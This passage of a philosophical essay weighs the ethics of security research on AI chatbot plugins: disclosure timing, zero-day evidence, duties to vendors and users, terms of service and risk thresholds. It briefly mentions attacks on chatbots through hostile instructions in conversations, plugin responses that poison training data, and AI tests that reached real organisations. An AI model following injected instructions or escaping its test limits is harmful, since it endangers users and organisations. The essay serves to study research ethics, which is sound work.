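All these rediscovery figures also predate AI systems that can search software for flaws by themselves. If many people give similar tools the same program to search, they may find the same flaws, which would raise q and weaken the case for silence. But the same tools could help an attacker turn a published description into a working attack, which would raise r. In the invented example, doubling q to 0.3 raises the expected harm from private notice to 21, so publication is better even with the weaker response, at 20. If r also rises to 0.8, the expected harm from publication rises to 32, and private notice is better again. So the fact that AI makes flaws easier to find doesn't by itself show that researchers should publish sooner. Faster rediscovery is a reason to tell the vendor sooner, but if attackers can also exploit published flaws faster, researchers have a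 reason to wait for the repair before telling the public.

### What happens after publication?

Publication seems to make vendors act. Arora and colleagues compared immediate publication with private notice followed by publication. According to Ozment's summary, vendors patched faster after immediate publication and were more likely to patch at all. The number of attacks also rose. In the terms of the example, both f and r went up, so the overall effect could still be harmful.

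Evidence also comes from AI products. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit showing that three companies' face-analysis products misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

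This suggests that naming a product leads its maker to improve it, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not show that the named companies improved more than these two unnamed ones. The case is also of little help with r, because an attacker can do little with the knowledge that a product often misclassifies darker-skinned women, whereas he could target an add-on that he knows receives passwords. The audit is therefore better evidence for the benefits of publishing than for the balance of benefits and harms.

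The best-known figures on attackers' behaviour come from Bilge and Dumitras's *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013). A zero-day attack exploits a flaw before the public knows of it. Bilge and Dumitras took a list of published flaws and looked up which malicious files exploited each one. They then searched download records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for the first appearance of each file. If a file appeared before its flaw became public, attackers must already have known about the flaw.

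One study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Of the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers were seen exploiting, 42% had an exploit in circulation within 30 days of disclosure.

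Supporters of publication and supporters of silence can both cite these results. Attackers had secretly exploited the 18 flaws for months, so silence would not have protected anyone from those attacks. But 15 of the flaws were used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure, and the great majority of the attacks came afterwards. If that pattern is typical, C_priv is usually much smaller than C_pub, as Rescorla supposed. There are exceptions, since attackers used one of the other three flaws to infect about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected the attack.

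The 100,000-fold figure is a poor guide to r, however. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software after it, so part of the increase may reflect this change in measurement. They selected flaws that attackers had already found, so their results are weak evidence about flaws unknown to attackers. They also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Their method missed attacks over the web, the kind that a flaw in a chatbot's add-ons would most likely allow. The results make it very plausible that publication attracts attackers, but they don't support any particular number for a chatbot.

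### Can researchers judge their own benefits?

The people who make these estimates usually want to publish. A paper can bring a job, a grant or an invitation to speak, and Rescorla noted that finders can profit from publicity and from selling related services even when society as a whole loses. The evidence is weak enough that this interest can determine the answer. In the invented example, a researcher who estimates q at 0.15 and expects the weaker response should stop at private notice, unless the wider benefits are large. If she estimates q at 0.3, she may publish. Either estimate would be hard to refute, and she could favor the higher one without being dishonest.

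USENIX asks authors to state and justify their assumptions about likelihoods, and to consider how someone not involved in the research would judge it. Stating assumptions is more useful if researchers also report the break-even point, where the answer changes. Outsiders can't check a statement like "We believe that the benefits outweigh the harms." If a paper instead says that publication does less harm than private notice when developers repair at least 79% of the flaws, they can compare that figure with how developers responded to earlier reports. They can also see when the answer depends on a number that nobody has measured.

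Asking an outsider whether the benefits outweigh the harms is more reliable than imagining the answer, since a researcher who is already convinced will probably imagine a reader who agrees. Real outsiders have interests too, and a vendor's employee may overestimate the harm of publishing as readily as the researcher underestimates it. But because the two are likely to err in opposite directions, a disagreement between them at least shows which assumptions need evidence.

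### Can anyone know the probabilities?

Some philosophers see a much deeper difficulty. James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that the effects of almost any act spread indefinitely, for example by changing who meets whom and therefore who is later born. We can foresee only a tiny part of these effects, so we have almost no idea which of our acts turn out best. If he is right, a table of four expected harms is of little use for deciding what to do.

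A common reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Publishing on Tuesday might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might publishing on Wednesday, and we have no reason to think either more likely. Hilary Greaves accepts this kind of reply for such cases in *Cluelessness* (2016), but she distinguishes them from complex cluelessness, where we have reasons to expect important effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Publishing a list of attacks on chatbots looks like a case of complex cluelessness, since it could lead vendors to adopt safer designs for decades and could also teach attackers a technique that works on systems nobody has built yet. We can't assume that these effects cancel out just because we can't measure them.

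That is a serious problem for the claim that publication does more good than harm overall. Even over the next year, the ranges are wide. In the invented example, if q could be from 0.1 to 0.3, the harm from private notice is between 7 and 21. If developers might repair from 50% to 90% of the flaws after publication, the harm from publication is between 5 and 25. A researcher with only those ranges can't tell which is better.

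But she can compare private notice with silence without knowing q. Notice leaves fewer flaws open, and attackers are no more likely to exploit the remaining ones than before, so the expected harm is lower for any q above zero. This assumes that someone repairs at least a few flaws, that the report does not leak, and that handling it takes few resources. Those assumptions are much easier to check than a forecast of what attackers will do.

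Something similar is true of giving notice before publication, a choice Iqbal and colleagues thought too uncertain to settle by its outcomes. A delay of 90 days gives attackers time to find the flaw. On the RAND figure, the chance that anyone does is 0.87%, so with H = 100 the delay adds at most 0.87 to the expected harm per flaw. If notice gets even 2% more of the flaws repaired by the time of publication, it prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 of expected harm, which outweighs the harm from the delay. The Chrome figures are less favourable. At least 60% of 10.8%, or about 6.5%, of flaws have a second finder within the first month, and if all of those finders were attackers, notice would have to get about 13% more flaws repaired. Users also go unwarned during the delay. Even so, the researchers could have made a reasonable consequentialist case for telling OpenAI first, and they gave up on it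 too quickly.

None of this removes Lenman's worry, because a private report has unforeseeable effects too. A consequentialist can reply that every act, including doing nothing, has unforeseeable effects, and that this is no reason to ignore the foreseeable ones. A critic who accepts complex cluelessness will answer that we still can't be confident that the foreseeable effects settle what is best overall. The critic seems right about this, so the calculation is better understood as a guide to the near-term effects on the people involved than to all the consequences.

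### Who bears the harm?

Suppose the invented example has 100 flaws, each in a different add-on. After private notice, 70 stay open and attackers exploit 15% of them, for an average of 10.5 successful attacks. After publication with the strong response, only 20 stay open, but attackers exploit half of them, for an average of 10. Publication therefore prevents half an attack on average, but it makes users of other add-ons safer by raising the risk for users of the 20 neglected ones from 15% to 50%.

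Those 20 add-ons are probably not a random sample. Their developers may have gone out of business or may lack the staff to make repairs, and their users may not read security news, especially in a foreign language. So the people who face the extra risk may also be the least able to protect themselves. A researcher who reported only the total of 10 would leave this out, though the users of those add-ons would want to know it.

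A consequentialist can respond by measuring outcomes differently. She might give extra weight to harms to people who are already badly off, or count an unequal distribution as bad in itself. The options differ by only half an attack, so a small adjustment would reverse the result. But she then has to decide how much extra weight to give, which adds another number that researchers could choose to suit themselves. She can also look for an option that spreads the risk more fairly, such as asking the vendor to suspend the neglected add-ons before anyone publishes. This is practical for many AI products because the vendor controls which add-ons users can reach.

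Neither response will satisfy someone who thinks users have a right not to face a higher risk for other people's benefit. On that view, the users of the 20 add-ons have a complaint even if the weighted total favours publication.

### Judging the practice instead of the case

A rule consequentialist avoids some of these difficulties by judging general practices, which are easier to assess with the available evidence. Nobody can say whether an attacker is about to find a particular flaw in an add-on, but researchers can measure how often people rediscover flaws in a large collection and how many vendors respond when they face a deadline.

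A general practice of publishing after a fixed period also has effects that a single decision to publish lacks. If vendors know that researchers usually follow it, they have a reason to repair flaws before the period ends. They have much less reason if a researcher decides case by case, because they can hope to persuade her that publication would do more harm than good. A fixed period also limits self-serving estimates of benefit and harm, since the researcher no longer chooses the date to suit her own paper.

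In an economic model by Arora and colleagues that Ozment describes, a coordinating body tells the vendor about a flaw and threatens to publish it once a deadline passes. Vendors prefer to write repairs slowly because that is cheaper, but the chance that an attacker finds the flaw rises with time. In the model, neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy is best. Vendors take too long without a deadline, and the best deadline is shorter than they would like. Ozment objects that the model does not properly weigh the harm of early disclosure against the risk of independent rediscovery, so it supports having a deadline more than any particular length.

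In a model by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, also summarised by Ozment, no single policy is best for every flaw. The time allowed for a repair should depend on how hard it is, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the software. When a flaw affects several vendors, no policy can guarantee that all of them will repair it. This matters for a chatbot whose add-ons come from hundreds of developers, because a researcher who waits for all of them to act may never publish, but publishing sooner will expose some users.

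A standard objection to rule consequentialism is that it requires people to follow a generally good rule even in a case where doing so clearly does harm. In the case of the medical implant, publishing after the deadline under the rule would frighten patients out of a useful treatment and prevent no attacks. A rule consequentialist can add an exception for flaws that nobody can repair and nobody will exploit. But if she adds one for every case in which breaking the rule would do more good, researchers will again have to estimate the consequences of each decision, with the uncertainty and bias that the rule was supposed to avoid. She needs exceptions that other people can check, such as one for flaws in products whose manufacturer no longer exists. A researcher's judgment that attackers were unlikely to be interested would not qualify.

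The rule also has to fit the products it governs. Most of the evidence comes from software that people installed on their own computers between the mid-1990s and 2017. Deadlines for that software had to allow time for the vendor to write a repair and for users to install it, which took months. A chatbot's vendor may need much less time to change its own servers, but more time to redesign how the model handles add-ons or to persuade hundreds of developers to change their add-ons. The rule-consequentialist argument therefore supports private notice followed by publication after a limited time well, but it gives much weaker support to any fixed number of days for deployed AI systems. Setting different periods for server changes and redesigns would be more defensible, as long as the researchers and the vendor could agree on which one the flaw required.

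## What duties do researchers owe, and to whom?

A study can do far more good than harm and still wrong somebody. USENIX asks authors to look for tangible harms, such as lost money, and for rights violations that leave nobody measurably worse off. If a researcher reads a stranger's conversations with a chatbot and never tells anyone, the stranger may lose nothing, but the researcher has still wronged them.

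Deontologists explain such complaints in different ways. Kant thought that people's ability to reason about what to do gives each of them a claim to respect. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is the best-known modern defence of contractualism, which Kohno and colleagues sum up as the view that we should act in ways nobody could reasonably reject. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), argued that there are several basic duties, not derived from a single principle, and that people recognise them by reflecting on particular acts, much as they recognise the axioms of arithmetic. But followers of all three could accept the duties that matter most in security research: not to harm people, not to use them merely as means, to respect their privacy and consent, and to keep promises.

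### Four duties and the people who can claim them

Researchers have a duty not to harm anyone their work affects, including people who have never heard of them. Someone testing whether a travel app leaks data might make a dozen bookings and fill a small guesthouse for a weekend, and the owner would lose real customers. The leader of a study also owes this duty to her own team. USENIX mentions that research on hate speech can distress the people who do it, and the same can happen to a research assistant who spends a month reading what a chatbot produces when its safeguards fail. If a test goes wrong, researchers also owe reparation, another duty on Ross's list. For example, a researcher who corrupts a developer's database owes that developer help in restoring it.

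The duty not to use people merely as means protects anyone whose work or cooperation a researcher needs. In the *Groundwork*, Kant imagines a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he never will. Kant objects that the lender "cannot possibly assent" to this treatment, because the lender agreed to make a loan, not a gift. A researcher would do something similar if she posed as a customer and asked a lone developer to add a calendar feature, only to see whether it leaked data. The developer might give up a weekend to help a customer, but could not agree to take part in an experiment without knowing about it. Paying the developer for the weekend would remove most of the harm, but the developer still would not have agreed to the experiment.

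USENIX expects researchers who deceive participants, even mildly, to explain the deception to them afterwards. The developer then learns the truth and can object, but it is too late for her to choose whether to take part.

Researchers owe respect for privacy to the people the information is about, whoever stores it. Kohno and colleagues test this duty with an imaginary company whose AI system matches applicants with jobs. Many people suspect the system of racial and gender bias. Thieves post the company's data online, including every past application and the matching model, and many applicants then ask everyone to delete it. A research group still has a copy and could use it to measure any bias and propose remedies. Kohno and colleagues conclude from a Kantian analysis that the group must not study the data. Future applicants have a right to fair treatment, but using the stolen applications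 to help them would treat past applicants solely as means.

Kohno and colleagues add that the group must not even write to the applicants for permission, since finding their addresses would mean using the stolen data. That seems too strict, because looking up an address to ask a question is a much smaller intrusion than analysing someone's whole application, and some applicants might be glad of the chance to decide. The applicants' complaint also doesn't obviously cover the stolen model. If the model reveals nothing about them, only the company has a claim over it, and it is unclear what sort of moral claim a company can have.

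Researchers studying a live product can often respect privacy by inventing the data. Iqbal and colleagues examined a plugin called Clinical Trial Radar, which collected users' diseases, earlier treatments and locations to suggest medical trials. Its developer had instructed ChatGPT to anonymise what users typed, but the researchers saw no sign that it did. A researcher can show this using an invented patient's details. Bystanders are harder to protect. A researcher who connects an AI assistant to her own mailbox exposes everyone who has written to her, and she cannot consent on their behalf, so she should use a mailbox of invented messages.

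A researcher who makes a promise to someone owes it to that person to keep it. In another of Kohno and colleagues' scenarios, a company's employee helps select papers for a conference and has promised to keep all submissions confidential. One submission describes a very serious flaw in her employer's product, which the company doesn't know about and will need a long time to repair. She owes her silence to the paper's authors, and the dilemma is whether she may warn her employer.

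### Absolute and pro tanto duties

In their Kantian analysis, Kohno and colleagues conclude that the employee may not break the promise made as a reviewer. The employee could not will a general rule that let reviewers break such promises, because peer review would then be impossible. They treat the duty as absolute, so it applies even if the flaw could harm millions of users.

Ross would analyse the case differently. He called the duties on his list "prima facie", by which he meant roughly what "pro tanto" means here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls this idea the most innovative part of his theory. The employee's promise is a reason not to tell her employer, and the danger to users is a reason to tell. If the flaw lets thieves empty bank accounts and the authors plan to say nothing for six months, she could reasonably decide that the duty to protect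 users is more pressing. If the authors plan to report it next week, she should probably keep her promise, whereas an absolutist would give the same answer in both cases.

On Ross's view, the promise still matters even if she breaks it. She should first ask the authors to release her from it, with the conference organisers' help. If she does tell her employer, she owes the authors an explanation and some effort to protect their credit for the discovery. A reviewer who thought the danger to users cancelled the promise would see no reason to do any of this.

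The absolute version lets authors submit a paper without wondering whether a reviewer will decide that theirs is the exceptional case. But absolute duties can conflict. If the employee had promised her employer that she would report every serious flaw, she would break an absolute duty whatever she did. Kohno and colleagues avoid this conflict by stipulating that the company's leaders had agreed to the confidentiality condition, but a real employee may not have that agreement.

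The pro tanto version is more believable, since few people would want the reviewer to stay silent about a flaw that was about to kill someone. Its weakness is that Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty is more pressing. According to *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, a set of lecture notes, he held that people must judge each situation separately. Two careful people may therefore disagree about the reviewer, and neither can prove the other wrong. A researcher who wants to publish may also overestimate how pressing her duty to warn the public is.

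### Can a company hold moral rights?

Iqbal and colleagues avoided this question by giving the rights to the people who run OpenAI. But the answer affects what duties researchers owe a vendor and who can release them from those duties.

A company can own property, sign contracts and sue, but legislators can grant or remove these legal rights for convenience, so they don't show that it has moral rights. Kant based people's claim to respect on their capacity to reason, and a company does something like this reasoning, since its board sets aims, its staff weigh reasons, and it can stick to a decision that few of them would have made alone. But people found companies purely to make money and dissolve them when the money runs out. If a company were an end in itself, as Kant thought people were, this would wrong the company, which is hard to believe. A company may still have narrower claims, such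 as a claim to have its contracts honored, because the people behind it rely on them.

A vendor's staff clearly have moral rights, and any of them can complain on her own behalf if a researcher deceives, insults or falsely accuses her. But the right that Iqbal and colleagues had in mind, to learn about findings before the public does, belongs to whoever holds the relevant job. If the engineer in charge of ChatGPT's apps leaves OpenAI on Friday, the claim to a report that arrives on Monday belongs to her successor. The best explanation is that the job gives its holder the power to protect users, so the researcher's duty is at least partly owed to users, though it can be fulfilled only through the vendor.

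This explanation also helps settle who can give permission. OpenAI can allow a researcher to send thousands of test requests to its own servers, because it bears the cost. It can't waive its users' privacy by letting her read their conversations. Its staff also couldn't release her from her duty to users by saying they would rather not hear about a flaw. In the case of the medical implant, no company or staff remain, yet Kohno and colleagues conclude on Kantian grounds that the researchers must disclose the flaw, even if most patients would prefer not to know, because patients have a right to informed consent.

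The question of company rights hardly arises with a lone developer, because she and the business are the same. The researcher's duties to her may also be more demanding. If she runs her own server, a burst of test requests that OpenAI would not notice could leave her with a bill or a broken service. Each plugin's published description also contained a contact email address. A large company's address would probably reach a department, but a lone developer's might be private, and a researcher who reprinted the description in a paper would spread it further.

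However, users have the same claim to the truth whether a developer is a large company or one person. The makers of a plugin called Reflect Notes said that it encrypted users' data from end to end, but when Iqbal and colleagues tested it, their conversation went to the plugin unencrypted. People who relied on the makers' statement are entitled to know that. The developer's circumstances are a reason for the researcher to check her finding carefully and word it fairly.

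### Are terms of service a promise?

To test a chatbot, a researcher usually has to accept its terms of service, which may prohibit automated requests or attempts to get around safeguards. USENIX asks authors who violate such terms to discuss their justification in the paper. It thus treats a violation as needing a reason but excusable if the reason is good enough, which is consistent with the view that accepting the terms creates a pro tanto duty to follow them.

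There is a decent case that accepting a service's terms creates a moral duty to follow them. The researcher chose to use the service, clicked "I agree" and received access in return. Ross's duty of fidelity covers implicit agreements as well as explicit ones, so the lack of an explicit promise matters little.

A researcher's duty to follow a vendor's terms of service is weaker than the duty to keep a promise to a friend. The vendor wrote all the terms, knows that hardly anyone reads them, and often reserves the right to change them. It also designs its defences expecting some users to ignore the terms. Scanlon argued that breaking a promise is wrong mainly because the promiser has knowingly led someone to count on her, and a vendor that expects users to break its terms is not counting on them very much. The duty still exists, because even a vendor that expects some abuse can reasonably expect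 most customers to pay, leave other people's data alone and not damage the service.

A researcher is also in a worse position in one way than an ordinary user, who breaks a rule he never read. She may have read the terms carefully and accepted them intending to break them, which looks much more like Kant's borrower, who makes a promise he doesn't intend to keep. Kant would ask whether she could will that everyone acted on her principle. If the principle is "I will accept any terms and break them when it helps my research", she could not, because a researcher's agreement would then be worthless. A narrower principle might pass, such as breaking a ban on security testing only on her own account and without touching anyone else's data, because vendors could still rely on their terms for nearly everything else. But she can make almost any principle pass by narrowing it enough, so she should also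 ask whether the vendor's staff could accept the narrower one.

The strength of the duty also depends on what the broken term is for. A limit on automated requests may protect a small developer's server and everyone who uses it, and curiosity would rarely justify breaking it. A ban on publishing test results mainly protects the vendor from criticism. If the ban would keep users from learning about a serious danger, the researcher's duty to them can override it, at least when she has asked for permission and has no other way to establish the facts. She would still have a duty to be open with the vendor about what she did. Someone who believes that promises must always be kept can't weigh duties this way, and has to say either that the researcher must obey the ban or that clicking to accept the terms was never a promise. Whatever the moral answer, a court may enforce terms that carry little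 moral weight.

Some researchers will remain unsure whether their click created a duty. Tarsney describes a similar case in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, in which a man in hospital, on a strong painkiller, agrees by text message to help a friend paint her house. He knows exactly what he wrote but not whether it binds him. Deontologists need some account of what to do in such cases. The same difficulty arises when a researcher knows her duty but not whether an act will breach it.

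### When does a risk breach a duty?

Kohno and colleagues imagine researchers who scan the internet for a study. In one version, the scan accidentally crashes insulin pumps in hospitals, although the researchers had tested it thoroughly and believed it was very unlikely to crash anything. In another, the pumps also crash, but the researchers had known that the scan might crash some machines, though they weren't thinking of insulin pumps, and went ahead because the results would help them publish. In a third, they took the same risk for the same reason, but nothing crashed. A duty only not to cause harm would permit what they did in the third version, even though they risked crashing other people's machines for the sake of a publication. The duty must therefore cover at least some risks.

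A duty can't rule out every act that might breach it. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) points out that almost any act has some chance of breaching almost any duty. Whatever someone does today might break a promise she has forgotten making. If any chance of a breach made an act wrong, almost every act would be wrong, including sending a chatbot an ordinary request, since it might crash the server. USENIX comes close to ruling out all risk when it calls it unethical to identify that an activity might have negative outcomes, do it anyway and then write about how to avoid them. It can hardly mean this literally, since elsewhere it asks researchers to minimise small risks, which assumes that some will remain.

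Huemer also considers the opposite rule, that a duty applies only when a breach is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the duty would almost never apply. The remaining option is a threshold, such as a 5% chance of harm, above which no benefit can justify the act. Tarsney asks why any particular number should be the right one. It seems odd that a 27% chance of breaking a promise could be acceptable while a 28% chance was strictly wrong.

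Tarsney answers his own question with stochastic dominance, an idea from decision theory. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose a researcher half remembers promising a developer to keep his name out of her paper, and she can't contact him to check. If she made no promise, naming him is worth 20 because it makes the paper more useful, and leaving his name out is worth 5. Like an absolutist, she ranks keeping a promise above any ordinary benefit and breaking one below any ordinary loss.

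| Choice | She promised (50%) | She did not promise (50%) | Chance of at least 5 | Chance of at least 20 | Chance of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit his name | Best (promise kept) | 5 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Name him | Worst (promise broken) | 20 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Omitting the name is at least as good in every column and better in two, so it dominates. If the chance that she promised falls to 49%, naming him has a 51% chance of reaching 20 and omitting him only a 49% chance, so neither option dominates. The 50% threshold follows from the ranking and the principle that one should never choose a dominated option. Some Catholic theologians defended a similar view, called "probabiliorism".

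As Tarsney admits, a 50% threshold is far too lenient for serious duties. A judge should not ignore a 49% chance that she is punishing an innocent person, and nobody should run a scan with a 49% chance of crashing insulin pumps. He offers the threshold as a minimum, and deontologists can argue for a stricter one. His argument also fits promises better than harm. He treats keeping a promise as better than any ordinary benefit, but a researcher achieves nothing of supreme value by leaving the pumps alone. If leaving them alone has only ordinary value, running the scan is not dominated unless a crash is certain, and the threshold disappears. Tarsney replies in a note that the argument works without assuming supreme value if, for other reasons, the researcher is uncertain enough about the value of her options, and that the threshold can then be close to zero. But the threshold would then depend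 on her general uncertainty, which seems a strange basis for what she owes hospital patients.

A further objection applies to any threshold, however well justified. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagined two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. According to Tarsney's account of the case, the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier above it. Shooting a murderer is right and shooting an innocent skier is absolutely wrong, but nobody knows whether either skier is innocent. The chance that each skier is innocent is just below the threshold, so it is right to shoot each one, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it, so it is wrong to shoot both.

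Researchers face the same problem whenever they repeat a test. Suppose a researcher tests 268 add-ons, the number in the plugin study's main sample. Each test has an independent 0.1% chance of destroying a stranger's data, and she may not impose a risk above 5%. Each test is well within that limit, but running all of them is not, because the chance that at least one destroys data is 1 − 0.999²⁶⁸, or about 24%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses the proposal that absolutists ignore very small chances of breaching a duty. That would avoid paralysis, but the researcher would still have to know whether to consider the 0.1% risk of each test or the 24% risk of the whole series.

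Tarsney replies that duties apply to each choice separately. A deontologist won't tell one lie now even to save himself from telling five later, so he already refuses to add up breaches across different choices. On this view, the researcher may run all 268 tests because she may run each one. The difficulty arises when a single act covers several cases. If a marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet, Tarsney says he still faces two choices, because he could spare either. If he could only hit both or neither, he faces one choice with too high a risk, and he must not shoot. So a researcher whose scanning program lets her deselect individual add-ons may scan them all, but if the program can only scan everything at once, she may not, even though the strangers face the same danger either way. Tarsney accepts that this kind of result is extremely counterintuitive, but argues that absolutists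 can't avoid having to accept some result like it.

Absolutists might instead limit their duty to not causing harm intentionally. Most researchers don't intend to harm anyone, so an accidental crash would not breach it. Huemer objects that people can't be completely certain of their own intentions, and that uncertainty returns when someone intends to harm a person who may be innocent. For example, a researcher might publicly identify a copycat add-on to drive its seemingly fraudulent developer out of business, when the developer may be honest. The limit also excuses too much, because the researchers who risked crashing other people's machines didn't intend a crash either.

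Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that duties apply to what people intentionally do, and that risk changes what they are doing. He thinks it is a mistake to start with a duty about harm that is certain and multiply it by a probability. In his example, a driver could save time by taking his truck across farmland where children who are too short for him to see often play. Tenenbaum holds that the driver may not do this, even to bring food to people in a famine. At harvest time, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, he should deliver the food that way. Tenenbaum treats the two journeys as different kinds of act, and does not assess either as a killing discounted by its probability.

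This view fits the insulin pump case well. Sending machines traffic that one knows may crash them is a different act from sending requests one has good reason to think harmless, whether or not anything crashes. The view could also explain why the 268 tests belong together, since the researcher intends to carry out the whole study, not just each test in turn. But Tenenbaum accepts that the likelihood of an outcome can affect whether an act is permissible, so researchers still have to judge when a risk is large enough to change what they are doing.

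Someone who thinks duties are pro tanto can avoid thresholds by giving each possible breach a finite weight and multiplying it by its probability. A 24% chance of destroying a stranger's data then counts heavily against the study without ruling it out. Tarsney objects that this gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology, because it closely resembles a calculation of expected harm. He is partly right, but a researcher who reasons this way can still give extra weight to harm she would cause herself, treat consent as removing a person's grounds for complaint, and accept that she owes reparation to anyone who loses data.

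Contractualists can add a reason for allowing some risks and not others. Nobody could reasonably insist on a principle that prohibited every risk, since it would also prohibit the tests that keep hospital equipment safe. But patients could reject a principle that let researchers endanger them for the sake of a publication, or without taking easy precautions. They could also reject one that counted each test separately, since a patient's concern is the chance that the whole study will harm him. So the researcher with 268 add-ons should judge her study by the 24%, and reduce that figure by testing on copies or dropping the riskiest cases before she asks whether the remaining risk is justified.

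## Does attacking no one make the study permissible?

Iqbal and colleagues stress twice in their ethics discussion that they attacked no one. A study that attacks no one avoids the most serious complaint that users and developers could make. But researchers can leave every user's data alone and still cost a developer money, damage an honest business or give a thief an idea.

### What researchers do to a live service

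The plugin researchers had to send requests to the developers' servers. A handful of requests barely burdens a developer, but the difference between testing a server and attacking it is partly the number of requests. The researchers' own taxonomy includes users who send so many requests that a plugin's server crashes. Someone who automated their tests and ran them thousands of times could accidentally crash a small developer's server. OpenAI advised developers to limit the rate of requests, but a lone developer may not have done so.

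Tests can also add to a chatbot's training data. At the time of the study, OpenAI by default kept users' conversations to train its models. The taxonomy includes misleading plugin responses that end up in training data, and a researcher who fills her conversations with hostile instructions may be adding a tiny amount of similar material unless she opts out.

USENIX discusses such work in its 2025 guidelines under the heading "Experiments with live systems without informed consent". It says researchers should consider people using the service for ordinary purposes, as well as the company that runs it. They should look for other methods, even harder ones, and scale the experiment down. They should also explain in the paper how they chose their method and why it was necessary, and the fact that someone has run a similar experiment before is not enough to justify theirs. The plugin study, which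 predates these guidelines, does well on scale, since the researchers' automated requests only fetched each plugin's specification and they installed only the plugins that looked suspicious. Its explanation is weaker, because the ethics discussion doesn't mention any burden the tests placed on OpenAI or the developers.

Some risks fall on people who have little to do with the service. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues recall Encore, a 2015 study that aimed to measure internet censorship, not to attack anyone. It still caused controversy because of the risks to users in countries with repressive governments.

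Researchers may also be wrong about whether they attacked anyone. In 2026, some AI developers' tests of their own models reached real organisations. Researchers therefore have to both intend a test to stay within its limits and verify that it did.

If a test turns out to have hurt someone, USENIX asks the researchers to take responsibility for the harm in the paper and describe what they have done to remedy it.

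### Doing harm and enabling it

Publication raises a different problem, because any harm comes through someone else's actions. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland use simple cases to distinguish the ways a person can be involved in an injury. If John pushes a cart down a hill and it hits Tom, John has done harm. If the cart is already rolling and John could stop it with a rock but doesn't, he has allowed harm. If a rock is already in the cart's path and John removes it, they say he has enabled harm. Most philosophers who reject consequentialism think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, so they need to know how enabling harm compares with each.

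A researcher who publishes a flaw resembles the John who removes the rock. She doesn't rob anyone, but she removes the ignorance that was keeping some attackers from doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes four views of such cases. Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count them as doing harm, because the harm results from something the person did. Philippa Foot counts them as allowing harm. Jeff McMahan and Fiona Woollard think some are doing harm and others are allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat them as enabling harm, which they place between the two. On their view, people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it.

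Under McMahan's test, removing a barrier merely allows harm if the person removing it also provided it, and it either needs her continued effort or has not yet started to work. By this test, someone who cancels a gift of his own money to a starving village allows harm, but someone who pulls away a firefighter's net while his enemy is falling towards it does harm.

Whether a researcher does harm by publishing her findings or only allows it depends on what barrier was protecting users. If the barrier was her silence, she only allows harm, because she provided that barrier and had to keep providing it. If it was the attackers' ignorance, she does harm, because she didn't provide that barrier and it needed no effort from her. The second description seems better, since the attackers' ignorance was protecting users before she had anything to keep quiet about.

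Foot's view also has a complication, because she describes enabling as removing a barrier to a harmful sequence already under way. That fits an attacker already searching add-ons for weaknesses, but not a reader who had never thought of attacking one until he saw the paper. Samuel Rickless, who agrees with Foot about enabling, says that opening a trapdoor under a man with a noose around his neck is doing harm, because nothing was threatening him before. One could say the same of giving a reader the idea for an attack, except that he still has to decide to use it.

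These theories are unlikely to settle whether a researcher may publish. An experiment by Barry and colleagues suggests that most people also care about culpability. When asked who should compensate the victim, participants treated enabling harm more like doing harm if the enabler was culpable, and more like allowing harm if he was innocent. People may be wrong to judge this way, but it seems right that a researcher who carelessly published a working attack would owe its victims more than one who had taken every reasonable precaution.

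### Does the attacker's choice shift the blame?

An attacker can choose not to use a published technique. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a principle in English and American law under which the "free, deliberate and informed intervention of a second person" who intends the harm normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. If morality works the same way, a thief who learns a technique from a paper is responsible for the thefts and the researcher is not.

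In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, Thomas Douglas lists three reasons someone might give for discounting the misuse of research: the scientist only allows the misuse, she foresees it without intending it, and it depends on another person's wrongdoing. Douglas doesn't say whether these reasons are good.

The third reason is hard to defend. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes Samuel Scheffler's remark that the idea is "an intuition in search of a foundation". Probability may explain part of the intuition. If publication raises the chance of an attack by 10 percentage points, and half of all attacks succeed, publication adds 5 percentage points to the risk of harm, while an attacker who goes ahead adds 50. But a researcher who calculates the expected harm of publishing has already included this difference, so she would count it twice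 if she also discounted the harm because an attacker would choose to cause it.

Bazargan-Forward imagines a construction worker who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. A vandal drives it and wrecks some property. The vandal behaves worse than the worker, but if he escapes, its owners may still demand compensation from the worker. Bazargan-Forward argues that the vandal also wrongs the worker by making him a contributor to damage he never wanted. This makes the vandal's guilt greater than it first seems, but it doesn't make the worker any less careless.

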